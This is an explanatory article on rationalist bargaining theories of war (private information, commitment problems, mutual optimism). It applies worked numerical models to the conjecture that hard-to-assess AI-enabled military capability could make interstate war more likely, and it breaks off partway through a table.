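# Private Information about AI-Enabled Military Power as a Cause of War

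## Why war between rational states needs explaining

Private information about military power enabled by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible cause of war. This idea combines an established theory in political science, which treats war as a failure of bargaining, with a newer observation that a growing part of what armed forces can do depends on AI and is hard for outsiders to measure. AI-enabled military power is the part of a state's fighting strength that depends on AI, in weapons, intelligence, planning, command or cyber operations. Private information is something relevant to the dispute that one side knows about itself and the other side does not know. If AI gives states more private information, rivals may misjudge each other more often, and some of those misjudgments may lead to wars that a settlement would have prevented.

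War kills people and destroys property, and governments know this before they begin. Whatever terms a war eventually produces, the two sides could have agreed to them beforehand and avoided these losses. The theory starts from the question of why they fight anyway, which Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls the inefficiency puzzle of war.

According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), analysts used to consider a war mostly explained once they had found a motive, such as land, status or empire. But most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with serious quarrels, so a motive alone cannot explain war. In the newer approach, now standard in textbooks, analysts take the quarrel as given and ask why the states could not settle it by negotiation.

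The political scientist James Fearon did most to establish the question in this form. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that several of the usual explanations do not answer it. A popular one is anarchy. No world government exists to stop states from using force, but that does not explain why they would choose to fight when a deal would spare them the losses of war. Nor is it enough to say that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose, because a deal might have given both of them even more.

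### The bargaining range

A small model shows why such a deal should exist. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, say a province that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, both greater than zero and both in the same units as the prize. (A state that cares little about the province therefore has a high cost of war in this sense, even if it expects few casualties.)

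A's expected payoff from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Each state will refuse any settlement that gives it less than its expected payoff from war, so B will let A have at most p + cB. Both states therefore prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total that war would destroy, so the range exists whenever that total is greater than zero.

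If p = 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. The prize is worth 1, so fighting destroys 0.2 of its value. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off than war. For example, if they divide the province in line with the likely result, 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, each gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

The existing border matters little. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, works through a case in which one side is unhappy with its share. Suppose A holds 0.8 of the province and B holds 0.2. B would get 0.3 on average by fighting, so it would rather fight than accept the status quo. But A expects only 0.5 from a war, so it can hand over 0.15, keep 0.65, and still do far better than by fighting. The two states cannot both be dissatisfied, because their values for war add up to less than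 the whole province. Even a state that is sure to lose has a little leverage. If A is certain to win at a cost of 0.1, it does as well by accepting 0.9 peacefully as by conquering the whole province. On this reasoning, relative power determines who gets the larger share but not whether there is a war.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both states know it exists even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither state prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. Third, the prize is divisible. The third assumption looks like the weakest, since some disputes concern a throne or a holy site. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Powell goes further, arguing that agreements better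 than war exist even over an indivisible prize, and that the real difficulty is getting states to abide by them.

### Blainey's thesis

The calculation above uses the same p for both states. In *The Causes of War* (1973), however, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars "usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He called war "a dispute about measurements", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book first appeared. According to a review for the Hoover Institution, his reasoning is that the weaker side gives way when everyone can see which side is stronger, but when the two sides' estimates conflict, neither gives way and they find out which is stronger by fighting.

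Blainey studied about three centuries of wars and found that leaders were typically optimistic when they began one. Besides armies, his account of strength includes how outside powers will behave, unity at home, memories of the last war, the ability to pay for the next one, ideology, and the leaders' personalities. The book's fourth edition, published in 2025, adds the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of that edition, quotes the book's central observation that opposing leaders each expected victory, though they could not both win.

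The same province shows how mutual optimism can block a settlement. If A believes it would win with probability 0.6 and expects war to cost it 0.1, it will accept no less than 0.5. If B faces the same cost but believes it would win with probability 0.7, it will accept no less than 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole province. Some division would still leave both better off than war, but their beliefs keep them from recognizing it. If B had put its chances at 0.5, it would have settled for 0.4, and the two could have reached a deal. Optimism therefore blocks a settlement only when it is large relative to the costs of fighting.

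### Fearon's objection

Fearon accepts this arithmetic but says it leaves the main question unanswered, which is how two rational governments would come to hold such different estimates. Blainey attributed the difference largely to moods and national pride, which means the governments were not being rational. Another possibility is that war is so complicated that analysts in two capitals, given the same facts, reach different conclusions about what a new technology or doctrine will do. Fearon finds this entirely plausible but classes it as bounded rationality, the reasoning of people who cannot work through everything they know. Fully rational states can disagree only because each knows something the other does not.

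This conclusion depends on what game theorists call a common prior, the assumption that both sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fearon takes the idea from John Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of games with incomplete information. Under a common prior, each government should doubt its own estimate, because it knows it has not seen the other's evidence. If the two pooled what they know, they would agree on p, see the bargaining range, and could pick a point inside it. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain war without an account of what stops the two governments from resolving their disagreement by sharing information.

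### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

States can have private information about their capability and their resolve. Capability determines a state's chance of winning a war, which is p in the model. Resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs of war for what is at stake, so a resolute state has a low c.

Fearon uses this distinction to show that Blainey's thesis is too narrow. Suppose A and B agree that p is 0.6, but A does not know B's cost of fighting. A less resolute B, with a cost of 0.1, will let A take up to 0.7, while a more resolute B, with a cost of 0.02, will let A take only up to 0.62. If A demands 0.68, the less resolute B will accept and the more resolute B will fight, even though A and B agree about their relative strength.

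A cannot rely on asking B whether it would fight, because the answer affects the terms of the bargain and so gives B an incentive to misrepresent. An incentive to misrepresent is the gain a state can make by overstating or hiding its strength or resolve. If A softened its demands whenever B declared that it would fight, B would declare this whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves a version of this for a simple bargaining game in which B can make any announcement without penalty. As long as A does not choose among demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

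The crisis of July 1914 fits the pattern well. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders discounted it because a bluffing Russia would have said much the same, and because on 18 July the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

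A state can also make its claims more believable with a costly signal, an act that a weaker or less resolved state would find too expensive or too risky to imitate, such as mobilising troops. But such acts often persuade because they are dangerous, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious.

Hidden capability works somewhat differently, because a state may want to look weaker than it is. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders and most European observers believed that Russia would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better information, because its intelligence service had studied Russian forces in Northeast Asia closely and it knew how a decade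 of reform, training and investment had changed its own army, which had seen little fighting. Japan repeatedly offered compromises during 1903, but Russia made no real concessions because it was confident that Japan was weaker and would have to settle for less.

Japan could in principle have explained all this. But Russia's leaders would have dismissed a bare assertion that Japan's army was good, and a convincing explanation would have meant describing how Japan planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Lake and Wan give battle plans as their general example of this problem. Fearon is careful not to claim too much from the case, and says that the theory of concealed capabilities had not yet been worked out.

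### Commitment problems

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side has private information. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

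States face a similar problem when there is an advantage to striking first. In the province example, with costs of 0.1 each, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55. No settlement will hold, even though both know all the numbers and would do better with a settlement than with war. Expected shifts in power and disputes over strategic territory can have a similar effect. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted, in large part because the Finns expected him to use them as leverage for further demands.

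Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause a war on their own. He suggests that they more often narrow the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error in judging an opponent. This makes the effects of first-strike advantages and private information hard to separate in practice. A weapon that rewards striking first and is also hard for outsiders to assess could contribute to war in both ways, so the presence of such weapons in a war would not by itself support the private-information account.

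### The hypothesis about AI

Fearon concedes that because states always have secrets and reasons to lie about them, these cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Military AI is a candidate for explaining the difference, if it varies and makes the information problem worse as it increases.

States already use AI in war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help set target priorities and assemble strike packages. The number of targets struck does not establish how much AI adds to a state's chance of winning.

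Much of this power is software, which an adversary cannot photograph. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that satellite images give a fair idea of an adversary's equipment and even its data centres, but reveal little about which algorithms are running inside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes and missiles, "escapes easy counting". They say existing methods of assessing it are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. They add that a cyberattack might have compromised one side's systems before a confrontation without that side knowing. Two states could then go to war with each believing that its chances were good.

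Rapid development of new capabilities may make this worse. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the war in Ukraine has cut development time from years to months, so a sound estimate of a rival's forces could be out of date within months. Slantchev's earlier notes mention that an untested but potentially decisive technology can make war more likely, because a great deal then depends on whether it works.

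The hypothesis is that as AI accounts for more of states' military power, rivals will disagree more about who would win a war, find it harder to settle the disagreement by talking, and therefore fail more often to reach bargains that both would prefer to fighting. This is a conjecture based on a theory and some plausible facts about software. None of the works just cited shows that such a disagreement has started a war.

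This argument could be wrong in several places. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that a few well-placed spies in a rival's leading AI project might learn most of what satellites miss. Combat use in Ukraine speeds up development but also makes the results visible. Past crises also raise a doubt about the theory. If hidden capability often mattered, leaders who met an unexpectedly stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders frequently revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He also allowed that bounded rationality might be the more important source of disagreements about power.

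The hypothesis also requires a state to know more about its own AI than its rival does. If the AI is new and has never faced a capable enemy, its owner may know little more about it than anyone else does. The assumption is easier to make about a tank or a war plan. When two governments are equally unsure how their AI would perform in battle, and know that they are unsure, neither has private information to misrepresent.

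## How hidden strength and hidden resolve lead to war in the models

The hypothesis about AI concerns a case in which B knows how well its own forces would fight and A does not. In the simplest model of such a case, A makes a single offer to divide the province, and B either accepts it or goes to war. B is either weak or strong. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and both sides know all these numbers. A does not know which type B is, only the probability q that B is strong.

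### The risk-return trade-off

B accepts any offer worth at least what it expects from war, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it is strong. A's only sensible offers are therefore 0.5, which either type accepts, and 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. An offer in between would give a weak B more than it needs, and a strong B would still fight.

| A's offer | A's payoff if B is weak | A's payoff if B is strong |
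| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous (B gets 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harsh (B gets 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.3, after a war |

This is the risk-return trade-off, the choice between a generous offer that any opponent accepts and a harsher one that a strong opponent answers with war. The harsh offer leaves A 0.3 better off than the generous one if B is weak and 0.2 worse off if B is strong. A therefore prefers the harsh offer when 0.3 × (1 − q) is greater than 0.2 × q, that is, when q is below 0.6. If q is 0.5, A expects 0.55 from the harsh offer, and the crisis ends in war half the time. A takes this risk knowingly, not through miscalculation, because offering the 0.5 that a strong B would accept would give a weak B more than it would settle for.

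Now suppose that a strong B also has an AI system for planning and targeting, which A cannot observe and which cuts A's chance of winning to 0.2. A strong B will accept no less than 0.7, so the generous offer leaves A only 0.3. The harsh offer gains A 0.5 if B is weak and still loses it 0.2 if B is strong. A therefore makes the harsh offer, risking war, whenever q is below 5/7 (about 0.71).

The effect depends on A's initial beliefs. If q is 0.65, A would make the generous offer without the AI system but makes the harsh one with it, so the risk of war rises from zero to 65 percent. If q is 0.3, A makes the harsh offer with or without the system, and the risk stays at 30 percent.

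Both results follow from the rule that A gambles when q is below d / (d + C). Here d is the difference between what a strong and a weak B will accept, and C is the total cost of war to the two sides. A secret AI system matters to the bargaining only to the extent that it increases d, so its secrecy hardly matters if it makes little difference in battle. d would stay at 0.3 and the cut-off at 0.6 if weak and strong Bs both had the system, A knew this, and it lowered A's chances of winning equally against each.

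Allowing more than one offer, as real governments can, does not necessarily prevent war. Once B has refused 0.2, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather concede 0.5 than fight for an expected 0.3. But a weak B that expected a better second offer would refuse the first one too. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, prove a general version of this for disputes in which one side has private information. They allow almost any sequence of offers, counteroffers and messages, and find that each possible outcome matches the outcome of some take-it-or-leave-it offer. Types up to a certain strength settle on the same terms, and stronger types fight. A state that could choose how to negotiate could therefore do no better than issue an ultimatum.

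Their proof leaves out tactics that change the value of war itself, such as a surprise attack. They also found that real crises with an ultimatum were not significantly more likely to end in war than those without one. That fits the theory, but a null result is weak support for it.

### Hidden resolve

The same game works with resolve in place of strength. Let A's chance of winning be 0.7 against either type of B, and let war cost B 0.25 if it is irresolute and 0.1 if it is resolved. An irresolute B will then settle for 0.05 and a resolved one for 0.2. The generous offer leaves A with 0.8. The harsh offer leaves A with 0.95 if B accepts and 0.6 if B fights, so compared with the generous offer A gains 0.15 or loses 0.2. A makes the harsh offer when the chance of a resolved B is below 3/7, or about 0.43. The rule is the same as before, and the cut-off is lower only because the two types are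 closer in what they will accept.

The two cases differ in how much war is worth to A. When B's resolve is hidden, war is worth 0.6 to A whichever B it faces. When B's strength is hidden, war is worth 0.6 to A against a weak B, 0.3 against a strong one, and 0.1 against a strong one with the AI system. In that case, A can learn about its chance of winning from B's behaviour. If q is 0.5 and there is no AI system, A begins with a 55 percent chance of winning, which falls to 40 percent if B refuses the harsh offer. With the AI system, a refusal lowers A's chance from 45 percent to 20 percent. When B's resolve is hidden, a refusal leaves A's chance unchanged at 70 percent.

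Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, give a historical example of hidden resolve and one of hidden strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

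### Whether any procedure can guarantee peace

Fey and Kenkel's result leaves open the possibility that A gambles because A chooses the terms, and that a mediator or an arbitrator would do better. Fey and Ramsay settle this question for every possible procedure at once. They call their analysis game-free because it does not specify who makes offers or in what order. They rely on Roger Myerson's revelation principle, which shows that two states can reach the outcome of any negotiation, however complicated, through a simple procedure in which each reports its type and neither gains by lying. If no such procedure always avoids war, then no negotiation does.

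Their main assumptions are these:

- The two states have a common prior, and one side's private information gives no clue to the other's.
- Either state can reject a settlement and fight instead, a condition they call voluntary agreements.
- A peaceful settlement wastes nothing, and private information affects only what war is worth to the states.

If peace is certain, a state runs no risk by posing as a stronger or more resolved type. All types must therefore expect the same settlement, because otherwise some would imitate whichever type did best. That settlement has to satisfy the type that expects the most from war.

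When only resolve is hidden, it is easy to find a settlement that avoids war. In the example, any settlement that gives B between 0.2 and 0.4 is at least as good as war for A and for both types of B. An arbitrator could propose 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, in line with the likely result of a war, and everyone would accept. Fey and Ramsay prove that a peaceful procedure like this always exists when the costs of war are the only unknown. They also show that a more resolved state can do better than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war. This gives states a reason to avoid the arbitrator. If the chance of a resolved B is 0.2, A expects 0.88 from an ultimatum but would get only 0.7 from arbitration.

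Hidden strength is harder to deal with. A strong B must get at least 0.5, so every B must get at least that much, which leaves A with at most 0.5. A would get 0.6 − 0.3q by fighting a B of unknown type, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 1/3. In that range no division satisfies both sides, so no mediator or series of talks can guarantee peace. When q is between 1/3 and 0.6, an arbitrator could keep the peace, but A would still risk war if it made the offer itself.

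With the hidden AI system, a strong B must get 0.7, which leaves A 0.3, while fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.5q to A. No procedure can therefore guarantee peace when q is below 0.6, whereas the threshold was 1/3 without the system. A's cut-off for gambling rises much less, from 0.6 to 0.71. In this example, the AI system limits what diplomacy could achieve more than it changes A's behaviour when A sets the terms.

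In the general theorem, both states may have hidden strength. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the total cost of war is at least as large as the chance that the strongest possible A would beat a B of unknown strength, minus the chance that an A of unknown strength would beat the strongest possible B. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, describes this condition as a budget, in which the prize must be large enough to give the strongest type on each side what it expects from war.

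When the two sides together expect more from war than the province is worth, an outside power can pay the difference to keep the peace. If q is 0.2, A expects 0.54 from war and a strong B expects 0.5, for a total of 1.04, so the outside power would have to pay 4 percent of the province's value. With the AI system, the total is 1.2 and the payment rises to 20 percent.

Even when some procedure could guarantee peace, the states may not use it. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with an earlier model by Reed, in which A makes the offer and its chance of winning can lie anywhere in a range. If all values in the range are equally likely, some procedure can guarantee peace if the costs of war are at least half the width of the range. A's own offer is certain to avoid war only if the costs are at least the full width.

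These results concern whether the risk of war can be zero, not how large it is. They also assume that one state can start a war alone. The results differ in models where both states must choose to fight, and this difference matters to the dispute over mutual optimism.

The common prior is the most doubtful assumption for military AI. It means that A knows how likely B is to have the hidden system and how much the system would help. That may be roughly true for an established kind of weapon, but A may not have considered that B could have a new kind. A would then think that offering 0.5 was enough to satisfy any B. A B with the system needs 0.7 and would refuse, so war would follow even though A had tried to be cautious.

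### Which unknowns about AI belong to which kind

Bils and Spaniel (2017) write in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* that studies of bargaining and war have mostly concentrated on hidden chances of victory and hidden costs of fighting. They add uncertainty about which policies a state prefers. Most of the unknowns about military AI concern the chances of victory or the costs of fighting.

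A state's capability depends partly on the quality of its AI models and on the hidden progress in data and computing that Sarah Kreps describes in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It also depends on how well the armed forces integrate those models, which may be harder for a rival to judge than the models themselves. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about AI and nuclear risk, people often expect too much of a new technology at first and may later trust it less than it deserves. The article also describes the difficulty of fully validating AI in critical systems as a main obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Two states with the same model could therefore get very different results from it in battle. A rival that had stolen a copy of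 B's model would still not know how far B's officers relied on it, or whether they were right to.

These unknowns belong to the unfavourable case in Fey and Ramsay's distinction as long as B knows the answers, because B's hidden AI changes A's chance of winning as well as B's.

AI also affects the cost of war. FPRI's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) notes that putting troops in harm's way carries a political cost, and suggests that autonomous weapons are changing this calculation. If B can fight with fewer soldiers at risk, its cost of war falls and it becomes more resolved. A may be able to see the machines, but it cannot easily see how much B's leaders feared casualties before, so part of the change in B's resolve is hidden.

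Even a publicly known fall in the cost of war makes hidden strength more dangerous, because it reduces C in the rule above. If the cost to each side in the example without the AI system falls from 0.1 to 0.05, A gambles when q is below 0.75 instead of 0.6, and no procedure can guarantee peace when q is below 2/3 instead of 1/3. A gambles at higher values of q because it loses less when the gamble fails, even though B's strength is no more secret than before.

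In Liu's model, what leaders themselves lose in a war matters separately from what their countries lose. If machines spare a government the political consequences of casualties, guaranteed peace can become impossible even when the war is as destructive as before. Liu finds that audience costs, the penalty that voters impose on leaders who back down, do not change whether a guaranteed peace is possible.

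The little evidence on whether robots make war politically easier is mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers in confrontation over a third country. In this model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic costs of fighting, or increasing the political benefits of war, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation also reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a proposed scenario. That finding covers only one scenario in one country, but it is a reason not to assume that robots make war politically easier.

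### Options short of war

So far B could only settle or fight. States also have options such as sanctions, limited strikes and cyberattacks, and AI may improve these too. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram 2023) shows that such options can reverse the usual link between hidden strength and war.

In one example, a challenger harms a defender, who can accept it, retaliate in a limited way or go to war. Either type of defender, weak or strong, gets 0 from accepting. A weak defender gets 0.05 from limited retaliation and 0.1 from war, so it goes to war. A strong defender gets 0.2 from war but 0.3 from limited retaliation, so it chooses limited retaliation. Without that option, both types would go to war.

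Their historical case is Israel's attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor. Israel regarded a nuclear-armed Syria as a threat to its existence, and it had a covert electronic-warfare capability that could temporarily disable Syria's air defences. The standard models suggest that a state with such strong private reasons and means to fight would go to war. Israel instead used the capability in a limited airstrike that destroyed a critical part of the nuclear programme.

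The result depends on what the hidden capability is good for. In Kenkel and Schram's models, stronger states fight less if their private strength improves their limited options more than it improves war. They fight more if it improves war more or makes limited options worse. Kenkel and Schram give privately known cyber-exploits as an example of a capability that helps with both. A hidden AI tool that finds such exploits might therefore let a state avoid a larger war. AI that coordinates thousands of drones in a ground offensive would probably have fewer uses short of war, so the standard prediction would apply. The hypothesis therefore needs to distinguish between military uses of AI, and testing it would take more than a general measure of how advanced a state's AI is.

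### Information and escalation

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) replaces the offers in the models above with gradual escalation. Two sides escalate until one concedes or there is a disaster that neither controls. Each side knows only its own estimate of what it would gain by prevailing. A side gets 1 if it concedes, 1 plus the gain if it prevails, and 0 if there is a disaster.

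In the model, peace becomes more likely when both sides learn more about their own stakes, even though neither shares what it learns and each therefore has more private information than before. This holds when the two sides start out alike, their stakes are independent, and neither becomes more optimistic on average. Better information spreads out each side's estimates of its stakes. A side that discovers it has little to gain concedes earlier, and one that discovers it has much to gain holds out longer. The early concessions matter more because the confrontation ends as soon as either side gives way.

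Higher stakes make war more likely, and this effect can outweigh the benefit of better information. Suppose each side's estimated gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The model then gives a probability of peace of about 0.84. If better information widens the range to between 0 and 1, the probability rises to about 0.87. If each side's gain then increases by 0.5, it falls to about 0.73. In this example, analysis that helped governments understand their own interests would make peace more likely, but not by enough to offset a large increase in the stakes.

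Sorokin and Winter restrict the result to stakes that matter only to the side that holds them. It therefore applies to hidden resolve but not to hidden military strength, which affects the other side's payoff too. The result also does not always hold when only one side learns more. If the two sides start out alike, a small enough improvement in one side's information still makes peace more likely, by about half as much as the same improvement on both sides. If they start out unequal, even a small improvement on one side can make peace less likely.

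## Whether two rational states can both expect to win

In the examples so far, B knew its own strength and only A had to guess. In most crises, each government has some evidence that the other lacks, and both may conclude from their own evidence that a war would go well for them. The two sides are mutually optimistic when their expected gains from war add up to more than there is to divide. Blainey thought that wars usually began with something like this optimism. Since 2007, game theorists have argued over whether it could ever lead rational governments to fight.

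### When optimism leaves nothing to agree on

Suppose A has a new AI targeting system. If the system works in battle, A is strong and wins with probability pH. If it fails, A is weak and wins with the lower probability pL. A puts the chance that the system works at qA, and B puts it at qB.

A then estimates its own chance of winning at pL + qA(pH − pL), while B estimates A's chance at pL + qB(pH − pL). After costs, A expects pL + qA(pH − pL) − cA from war, and B expects 1 − pL − qB(pH − pL) − cB. These add up to 1 + (qA − qB)(pH − pL) − cA − cB. The province is worth 1, so no settlement satisfies both sides when

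(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB.

The left side is the size of the disagreement multiplied by how much the system changes A's chance of winning. Let pH be 0.8, pL be 0.4 and each side's cost be 0.1. If A is 90 percent sure that the system works and B gives it a 20 percent chance, the left side is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is more than the total cost of 0.2. A thinks it would win with probability 0.76 and will accept no less than 0.66 of the province. B puts its own chance at 0.52 and will accept no less than 0.42. These minimums add up to 1.08, so no division of the province satisfies both. If B instead gives the system a 50 percent chance of working, the left side falls to 0.16. B will then accept 0.3, and any share for A between 0.66 and 0.7 satisfies both.

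Two sides can be optimistic in this sense even if one of them expects to lose. If A put its chance of winning at 0.45 and B put its own at 0.8, no settlement would be acceptable to both. Even a strong disagreement about whether the system works would not prevent a settlement if the system made little difference to the outcome. With these costs, A could be certain that the system works and B certain that it fails, and they could still settle as long as it changed A's chance of winning by less than 0.2.

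Two governments reasoning correctly from a common prior could put the chance that the system works at 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose both began by thinking it had an even chance of working. A then ran a trial that is right 90 percent of the time, and the system passed. B has a report that the system fails, from a spy who is right 80 percent of the time. If the errors of the trial and the spy are unrelated, anyone with both pieces of evidence would put the chance that the system works at 9/13, or about 0.69. A's chance of winning would then be about 0.68, and any share for A between 0.58 and 0.78 would be better for both governments than war.

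### Why an enemy's readiness to fight should lower one's confidence

The two governments might reach 0.69 without exchanging any secrets. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) shows how with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A naive Alice would play if she rolled a 4, 5 or 6, because she would then beat an average roll. But Bob reasons in the same way, so he will not agree to play with less than a 4. If Alice has a 4, she can at best tie, so she should decline, and so should Bob if he has a 4. That leaves only 5s and 6s in play, so a 5 can at best tie, and both should decline with a 5 as well. If both play only with a 6, they are certain to tie and lose the fee, so they never play.

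The same reasoning applies to the targeting system. If B would fight only after receiving a report that the system fails, A can infer from B's willingness to fight that B has such a report, and A should lower its estimate from 0.9 to 0.69. B should likewise infer that A's trial went well and raise its estimate from 0.2 to 0.69. Their estimates now match, so their optimism disappears and they can settle.

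Fey and Ramsay prove that this happens in every game that meets certain conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior and draw consistent conclusions from what they know.
- War occurs only if both sides stand firm, and either can have a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the true balance of power, but not on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.
- War costs both sides something, and both know that it is happening whenever it happens.

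The proof starts from all the situations in which the two sides would end up at war. In each of them, A must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from settling, because otherwise it would settle. The same must then be true on average across all of them, and likewise for B. Because both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, the two sides' average chances of winning must add up to exactly 1, and so must their average shares of a settlement. After costs, war therefore leaves the two sides with less in total than a settlement would, so they cannot both do at least as well on average by fighting, and there can be no such situations.

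The averages cover the same situations only because war is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the term with the example of a class whose teacher is late. If each student knows this but thinks that nobody else does, the knowledge is only mutual. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The outbreak of a conventional war makes the war common knowledge in the same way.

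The result builds on Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, which showed that two people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates of the same thing if those estimates are common knowledge. Economists then proved that two traders cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset, since one trader's eagerness to sell gives the other reason to doubt the asset's value. Fey and Ramsay treat war as a trade of this kind. In their version, the outcomes of both war and its alternative are uncertain, and the two sides need common knowledge only of the decision to fight, not of each other's estimates.

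The theorem still holds even if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies. It can fail if a leader rules out the true situation, or if the two sides start with different prior beliefs.

### Whether a state can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to the condition that either side can secure a settlement unilaterally. Their counterexample contains no uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. B would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules A can force B to accept the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Peace therefore results from A's ability to impose it, not from either side's beliefs.

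Fey and Ramsay summed up their theorem by saying that if two governments on the point of war had a hotline, at least one of them would call with an acceptable proposal. Slantchev and Tarar built a model with such a hotline. In it, state A is content with the existing division and state B is not, and A can prolong the talks whenever B rejects an offer. A concedes nothing in any equilibrium, because B cannot fight without A's consent. Slantchev and Tarar call this result silly, and they doubt that a real B would put up with endless talks when it could attack. They also show that the theorem requires two conditions together, that either side can impose peace and that the terms of peace do not depend on what the two sides do. If either condition is removed, war occurs when the two sides are optimistic enough.

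Slantchev and Tarar's account uses the risk-return trade-off. They call A optimistic when it thinks B is unlikely enough to be strong that the harsh offer is worth the risk, and they call B optimistic when it is strong. With only these two types of B, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay had objected that A is no longer optimistic once B has refused, and would settle if the rules allowed another offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this is true only of models with two types. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and war costs each side 0.1. A first offers 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A can make one final offer, A offers 0.4, which still leads to war half the time.

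Slantchev and Tarar also reject the comparison between war and trade. An offer to trade reveals confidence, because a trader who expects to lose from the trade gains nothing by offering it. But a weak state may threaten war in the hope that its enemy will back down, so a threat is poor evidence of strength unless a costly signal supports it.

### War without mutual optimism

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe their 2007 model as a "thought experiment" rather than a realistic picture of conflict, and turn to models in which either side can start a war. War does occur in these models, but Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism still does not explain it.

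Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, first reject Slantchev and Tarar's definition of mutual optimism because B knows the true odds in that model, so only A can be optimistic or pessimistic. They add that the definition is circular, since it counts A as optimistic at exactly the point where A starts to risk war. It also has the odd result that, once A is willing to gamble, more optimism means less war. In the earlier example, A made the harsh offer whenever the chance of a strong B was below 0.6. If that chance is 0.5, war follows half the time, but if it is 0.1, war follows only a tenth of the time.

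The example of a new and unproven weapon in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) comes closest to military AI. Fey and Ramsay mention poison gas, the tank and the early military drone. In the example, each side is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither, and knows only its own position. The table gives a state's chance of winning.

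| The state's own position | Enemy can attack with it | Enemy has only a defence | Enemy has neither | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can attack with it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
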